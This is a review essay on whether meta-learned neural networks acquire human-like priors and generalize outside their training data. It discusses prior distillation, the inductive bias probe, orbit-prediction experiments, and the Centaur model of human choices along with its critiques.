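*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method gives the network a good starting point but not a real prior. A Bayesian learner would not change its mind because it had reread the same ten strings. McCoy and Griffiths had let the network go over its examples only 6 to 15 times. When Well and colleagues continued, the network increasingly memorized the examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

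They also tested whether the network had learned to count, using a language in which every string has some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After ten examples with at most four of each letter, the network correctly predicted the end of the string for up to 51 of each. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each, it was correct only up to 38. The Bayesian learner found the exact rule, which works for any number. The network generalized far beyond its examples, so the starting weights gave it a useful bias, but it got worse with more evidence, which a learner with the right prior should not do.

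In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) question whether the network learned to prefer simple languages. Their networks did just as well when the training languages were mostly complex. Training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language required something useful, such as counting. A network whose prior matched its training tasks would have put all its probability on that one language and failed on the others. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-learning gave the networks reusable mechanisms, such as counters.

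### Adding human answers

In the 2019 experiment with instructions in made-up words, recurrent networks got almost none of the new instructions right. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer on a long series of made-up languages, each with its own rules. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to carry out a new instruction. With its weights frozen, it then took the same test as 25 people. In the best run, its most probable answers were all correct, and when it sampled its answers, 82.4% were correct, compared with 80.7% for people.

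The network made human-like errors partly because Lake and Baroni put such errors in its training data. They replaced some correct answers with word-by-word translations and misapplied rules, at about the rates they had seen in people. A network trained without these errors predicted people's answers less well. A hand-written model with the same rules and types of error predicted them as well as the full network did, so the match mostly shows that meta-learning can install a chosen bias. Even with human-like errors in its training, the network did not fully match people, since word-by-word translations made up 56% of its errors and only 24% of theirs. Its error rate was under 1% on standard tests with new words and word combinations, but those tests did not include new sentence structures.

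In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang separated the contribution of the prior from that of the human answers. They trained some networks only on tasks drawn from a Bayesian model, some only on human answers, and some on the tasks first and then the answers. The table shows the log-likelihood each network assigned to new human answers, where values closer to zero are better.

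| What people had to learn | Bayesian tasks only | Human answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Logical rules | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Shepard's categories | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Invented instructions | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

The combination did best every time. The human answers corrected priors that didn't match people's judgments. For instance, given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favored multiples of 6 and gave even numbers a probability of only 0.05. People were much more inclined to accept any even number, and the network learned this from their answers.

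The improvement extended to 11 logical rules for which the network had not trained on any human answers, although the researchers had used answers about those rules to check its progress. It also extended to another study of Shepard's categories, with different participants and instructions. A network trained on the first study's answers predicted people in the second almost as well as one trained on the second study itself (−5,331 compared with −5,299). Both tests used the same kind of task as the training.

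### A network that had never seen a language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, moved much further from the training tasks. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion symbols generated by small random programs, with no real text. Each program kept track of 8 to 32 numbers, updated them with random formulas, and converted eight of them into one of 256 symbols at every step. Every training sequence came from a new program, so the network could predict a sequence only by finding its regularities as it went along.

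The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages, written in the same 256 symbols. Guessing uniformly among the symbols would take eight bits per symbol. After a million symbols, or about 200,000 words of English, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per symbol, depending on the language. It also compressed computer code, DNA and piano music better than standard compression programs.

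This is the strongest evidence that a meta-learned prior can be useful far from its training tasks. However, the artificial sequences resembled text in their symbol frequencies and in the links between distant symbols, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the training settings based on how well the network did on natural language. Its predictions were also worse than those of language models trained on text.

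Predicting text well does not show that the network generalizes like a person. In the closest comparison with people, the network had to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare, but almost any learner with an approximate sense of size would too.

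### Do pretrained networks share human biases?

Large language models train on text that contains a huge variety of tasks, so their ordinary training may work like meta-learning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that this training gives them very different biases from those of untrained networks, including a readiness to learn rules from a few examples. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a smaller, meta-trained network learned a rule better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed, as people do.

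A network's training objective also affects its biases. To turn "The child who can swim is hungry" into a question, a learner could move the first auxiliary verb ("can") or the main clause's auxiliary ("is"). Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe early recurrent networks that learned a rule based on word order. In later work by Ahuja and colleagues, networks trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the rule based on sentence structure, as people do.

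Supporters of this view acknowledge important differences between language models and people. *Whither symbols* notes that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter a model's behavior in unexpected ways, and that models trained on 10 to 100 million words, about as many as people need, are much less capable. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models do not always generalize as people seem to.

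The more skeptical view is that these networks match people only on the kinds of task the networks were trained on. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's results show that useful learning can extend well beyond those tasks, but we have little evidence that human-like biases do. The counting results show how a network can follow a rule well past its training examples and then stop following it.

The effect of meta-learning also depends on the network's architecture. When Goodale and colleagues used a type of network that cannot count, the benefits of meta-learning disappeared. McCoy and Griffiths found that their prior transferred less well to transformers than to the older kind of network they used. Networks trained on the same tasks can therefore end up with different biases, so training a network on the problems people face does not guarantee that it will have human priors.

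## What priors predict about imitation outside the training data

With enough training data, an imitator can copy people closely on the inputs the data cover, even if it doesn't share their priors. On other inputs, its different priors can lead to very different answers, unless the training data also show how people respond to things that are new to them. The largest test so far is Centaur, a language model trained on millions of human choices. It predicted people's behavior fairly well in several new experiments, but did worse when it had to act like a person on its own.

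### How a close copy can go wrong

The argument that imitation can fail off-distribution has four steps:

1. Training penalizes an imitator only for errors on inputs that occur in the training data.
2. Many different functions reproduce people's answers on those inputs equally well.
3. The imitator's training bias determines which of these functions it learns.
4. Whether it agrees with people on other inputs therefore depends on that bias.

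Suppose a person answers y = x at every whole number from 30 to 70. The imitator is a Gaussian process with a mean of 50 and almost no noise. It has a Matérn 1/2 kernel with a length scale of 8, one of the kernels that Akata and colleagues compared with language models' answers. Between 30 and 70, its predictions are never more than 0.04 away from the line. With this kernel, only the nearest example on each side affects a prediction, so above 70 the prediction depends only on the person's answer at 70:

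m(x) = 50 + (70 − 50) × exp(−(x − 70) / 8)

At an input of 100, the exponential is e^(−3.75), or about 0.023, and the prediction is 50.5, whereas a person who continues the line predicts 100.

| Input | Person | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 60.7 |
| 80 | 80 | 55.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

A million more examples between 30 and 70 would not change the prediction at 100. Adding the person's answer at 100 would correct that prediction, but the imitator would still predict only 60.5 at 85, because under this kernel, inputs that far apart are almost unrelated. An imitator limited to straight lines would have needed only two examples to match the person everywhere. So how much of the input range the data must cover depends on the imitator's bias.

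Someone who saw the imitator answer correctly for inputs from 30 to 70 would probably expect it to output 100 for an input of 100, because they would expect that of a person. If the imitator is a Gaussian process, they could see how uncertain its prediction is from the standard deviation, which at 100 is 99.97% of what it would be with no data. An ordinary ReLU network outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

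This imitator is an extreme case. ReLU networks usually extrapolate in straight lines, and the evidence that language models' priors favor rough functions is weak. The argument shows that a good fit to the training data is not enough to establish that imitators will succeed outside that data, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

### When the data show people extrapolating

An imitator may not need to share people's priors if it can learn to predict what those priors lead people to do. Suppose the training data come from thousands of function-learning sessions. In one, a person saw examples with inputs from 10 to 20 and then predicted the output at 30. In another, a person saw inputs from 50 to 90 and predicted the output at 120. The imitator learns to predict each person's answer from the examples that person saw and the new input. It could then learn that people usually continue at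 the slope of the last few examples, and that their answers tend to be a little too low.

When a new person who has seen inputs from 30 to 70 has to extrapolate to 100, this imitator only has to interpolate between sessions it was trained on. Even an imitator with a Matérn 1/2 kernel could do this well if its inputs were the last output, the slope and the distance beyond the examples, and if the sessions covered all three densely enough.

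Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use a similar change of inputs to help networks extrapolate. Instead of predicting f(x) from x directly, a network starts from a familiar input x′ and learns how the output changes as the input shifts:

f(x) ≈ Ψ(f(x′), x − x′)

The network learns a function Ψ from points on the line y = x between 30 and 70. On this line, increasing the input by 30, from 40 to 70, also raises the output by 30. To predict the output at 100, the network can start at 70 and apply the same shift. The training data include both the starting point and the shift, but never together.

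The method still relies on the bias that a shift has the same kind of effect from a new starting point. This can fail on an arch, where a shift that raises the output on one side lowers it on the other. Ousherovitch and Wang extend the method from single inputs to whole tasks, such as predicting a cannonball's path at a higher speed than any in the training data. They acknowledge that it works only when the new task differs from familiar ones by a kind of change found in the training data.

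To predict people's extrapolations, an imitator needs data that includes cases that were new to the people themselves, along with a record of what those people already knew. Confident answers to familiar questions would not be enough, however many there were, and most human writing doesn't record what the writer had seen before. The cases must also be varied, because the way people extend lines and arches doesn't determine how they extend a V. Different people continue a V in very different ways, so an imitator would have to learn how people differ as well as what they do on average.

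The original argument then applies again to new kinds of extrapolation, because many rules for predicting how people extrapolate will fit all the recorded sessions but disagree about a kind that the sessions don't include. This matters most in situations nobody has faced, since no human answers to them exist yet.

Two experiments described earlier support both the reply and this limit on it. The language model that Loo and colleagues trained to imitate people handled new combinations of familiar parts but mostly failed on an unfamiliar concept. In the comparison by Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, training on human answers worked best in networks that already had a roughly suitable prior.

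### What an in-context match can tell us

If a language model sees the five examples in its prompt and extrapolates exactly as people do, its in-context prior matches people's on this problem. The same model might extrapolate differently after being fine-tuned on people's answers between 30 and 70, because what it learns from fine-tuning depends on its training bias. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, in-context learning and fine-tuning led to very different generalizations.

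The match is still indirect evidence about the training bias, because training produced the in-context prior. If the model had never seen similar problems, its training must have generalized in a human-like way at least once. If its training text contained many rising lines, or described the psychology experiment itself, many different training biases could have produced the same match. Researchers usually can't tell which happened, because developers rarely publish training data.

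The in-context prior is direct evidence when the model imitates from examples in its prompt, as when it reads a person's past decisions and predicts the next one. Even then, the evidence covers only the kinds of problem researchers have tested.

### Testing what a network learned from prediction

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which measures training bias more directly. It tests whether a network that predicts well has learned to generalize according to the true state of the system it predicts, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. Researchers repeatedly fine-tune copies of the network on small, made-up tasks that depend only on this state, then examine how the copies extrapolate.

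In the simplest case, a walker moves along a row of five positions, starting at position 1. The network has learned to predict sequences of moves, which can be right (R), left (L) or staying put. The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
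3. Have the copy label new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network generalizes by position, it should always give R and RRL the same label. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels. Two measures capture this, where m(x) is the label that a fine-tuned copy gives to sequence x:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for sequences that lead to the same state

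D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for sequences that lead to different states

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Both are needed, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB. Since the labels are random, even a perfect network would give two different states the same label about half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

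The table shows results for the walker and for the board game Othello, where the state is the board. It compares networks trained to predict moves with networks that started the made-up tasks from random weights. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
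| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, random weights | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal Othello move at least about 90% of the time. But training on moves had not improved its R-IB, and its D-IB was lower than that of a transformer with random weights. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned to distinguish boards only as far as it needed to predict legal moves.

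An imitator could fail in the same way. If two situations always led people to the same action in the training data, the imitator can fit that data without learning the difference between them, even if people would act differently in each once circumstances changed.

### A different law for every sample

In their orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The state now consisted of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers used a version of the probe that handles continuous quantities. The fine-tuned copies of the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

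The inconsistent laws of gravity mentioned earlier came from a program that searched for a formula to match the fine-tuned network's force predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a model that received the true state.

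The strange formulas are less informative than they look, because a program that searches for formulas always returns one. Five different formulas may only mean that the predictions were inaccurate in five different ways. The stronger result is that accurate orbit prediction did not help the network predict forces well from a few examples. Training on simpler systems with only two bodies of similar mass didn't solve the problem.

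Changing how the network learns can make a difference. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original design made the task needlessly hard. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network initially represented neighboring positions as no more similar than distant ones. They found that after training, the network's internal map of space was still distorted, and points on a circle had broken up into four fuzzy clumps.

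They gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the networks to recover from such errors.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough if the time steps are short:

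next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical.

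Liu and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, which measure how well a weighted sum of a network's internal signals matches a given quantity. The table shows the share of variation in each quantity that the probe explained (R²).

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks trained on the same kind of orbits thus formed different internal representations, depending on the length of their history. Those with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately but represented force less well, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the worse representation of force.

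This does not fully overturn the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues simplified the problem to one planet around a fixed sun, which removes the masses from the law, and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. A linear probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use when it learns something new, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues designed a test of behavior. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to do better in radically new situations, but did not test this.

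The researchers also needed to know the physics to find this remedy. They chose two positions because Newton's equations require two. Nobody knows of a similarly simple constraint that would make an imitator generalize like a person.

### Centaur

The language model Centaur can be used to test the reply that imitators can learn how people behave in new situations. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million responses from 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and transcribed them as text. They made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset, Psych-101. They computed the training loss only on the people's responses, and the added weights amounted to 0.15% of the original model.

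Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101:

- **A new cover story.** In a task where people learn which choices tend to lead to rewards, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in Psych-101's version.
- **A new structure.** People chose repeatedly between three options with unknown rewards, while the most similar experiment in Psych-101 had two.
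- **A new domain.** People answered logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test.

The table converts the published scores into the typical probability each model gave to what the person did. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
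| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | none |

Training on people's responses helped in every case, and Centaur also did well on six further experiments outside Psych-101, including moral decisions and economic games. These results are good evidence that an imitator can learn something about people that carries over to new experiments.

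The experiments were only partly new. The magic-carpet task had the same structure as the spaceship task. Psych-101 had no experiments of this kind with exactly three options, but it had some with two and some with more than three, so predicting choices among three was closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. The cognitive model did poorly on the three-option task partly because its settings came from the two-option task.

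Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and Centaur scored poorly on it. Questions on the Law School Admission Test have five possible answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer a probability of 20% would have scored slightly better than Centaur. In that case, Centaur's advantage over Llama might come mostly from being less confident in its wrong predictions.

Binz and colleagues also used the same data and method to train a smaller model, Minitaur, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It predicted people's behavior well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in others. This is what the argument about imitation predicts, because the two models learned from the same human responses and differed only in the network they started from.

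### Predicting a person and acting like one

In the tests above, Centaur was given everything a person had done so far and predicted only the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can do this well without being able to produce human behavior on its own.

Suppose a person chooses between two options 100 times. The first option is better at the start, the second becomes better halfway through, and the person switches after 55 choices. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, missing only the switch, but it will never switch if it makes the choices itself.

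Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a task like this and had it make each choice based on its own earlier ones. It adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Untuned Llama was worse at predicting choices, but the way it adapted was closer to what was expected. However, the comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, not people.

In one of their other two tasks, both of which used human data, people choose between two options and explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option. They found that the number of choices left did not affect this rate as it does in people, and that the rate did not improve over time as people's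 does. Centaur can therefore match people on some measures of behavior and differ on others.

The remaining task, a card-sorting test with an unstated rule that sometimes changes, was not in Psych-101. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A model designed for the task predicted people's behavior better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like them.

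A model that acts on its own also creates its own off-distribution inputs. After it makes a few choices that a person wouldn't, its history no longer resembles any in the training data. Small errors built up in a similar way in the orbit networks. Adding noise to the training histories helped those networks, and it might also help a model that imitates people.

### What Centaur relies on

Another critique, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu, attributes much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the researchers removed the task from the prompt. On other tasks, they removed the person's earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than the cognitive models.

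Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction always to answer "J", or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false one, and on two with only the choices. It always did best with the original text.

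Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The false instruction is weak evidence for this, because the prompt also contained the record of a person who had not been answering "J" every time. Someone asked to predict that person's next choice would be right to trust the record over the instruction. Centaur's scores also dropped when text was removed, which shows that it made some use of that text.

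The results weaken the evidence from new experiments. If people tend to repeat or alternate their choices in much the same way across tasks, a model can predict their choices in a new experiment fairly well without knowing how the new task affects them. A fairer test of extrapolation would use people's first responses to a new task, when there are no earlier choices to copy.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that other language models came close to Centaur on the spaceship-style task when given only information about the task's structure. Some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. So a model can score well on this task without being trained on people's choices, and we can't tell from the score how it arrives at its predictions.

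In the critique *Centaur*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues report that the Centaur model behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Science (2025) describes two of their examples, in which Centaur recalled far more digits than people can and responded with superhuman reaction times. People forget digits because their memory is limited, a constraint Centaur lacks because the whole list is in its prompt. It would forget digits only if its training data showed people failing at lists of that length.

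Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make the related point that Centaur could have learned almost any regular behavior, including memories that improve with time. Binz and colleagues found that, in economic games, the trained model was 64% accurate at predicting people and 35% accurate at predicting an artificial agent. But that result reflects what Centaur had learned from its data, and a model that could just as easily have learned behavior unlike people's depends heavily on having the right data.

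Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur received. Some of the original participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly. A difference between Centaur and people in a new experiment could therefore come from the format rather than from different expectations.

Binz and colleagues seem not to have published a reply to these criticisms. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not responded by publication. Their original paper addresses part of the criticism, since it includes tests on new experiments and a few in which Centaur continued from its own choices. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had not refuted the broader research program but had done enough to "shift the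 burden of proof."
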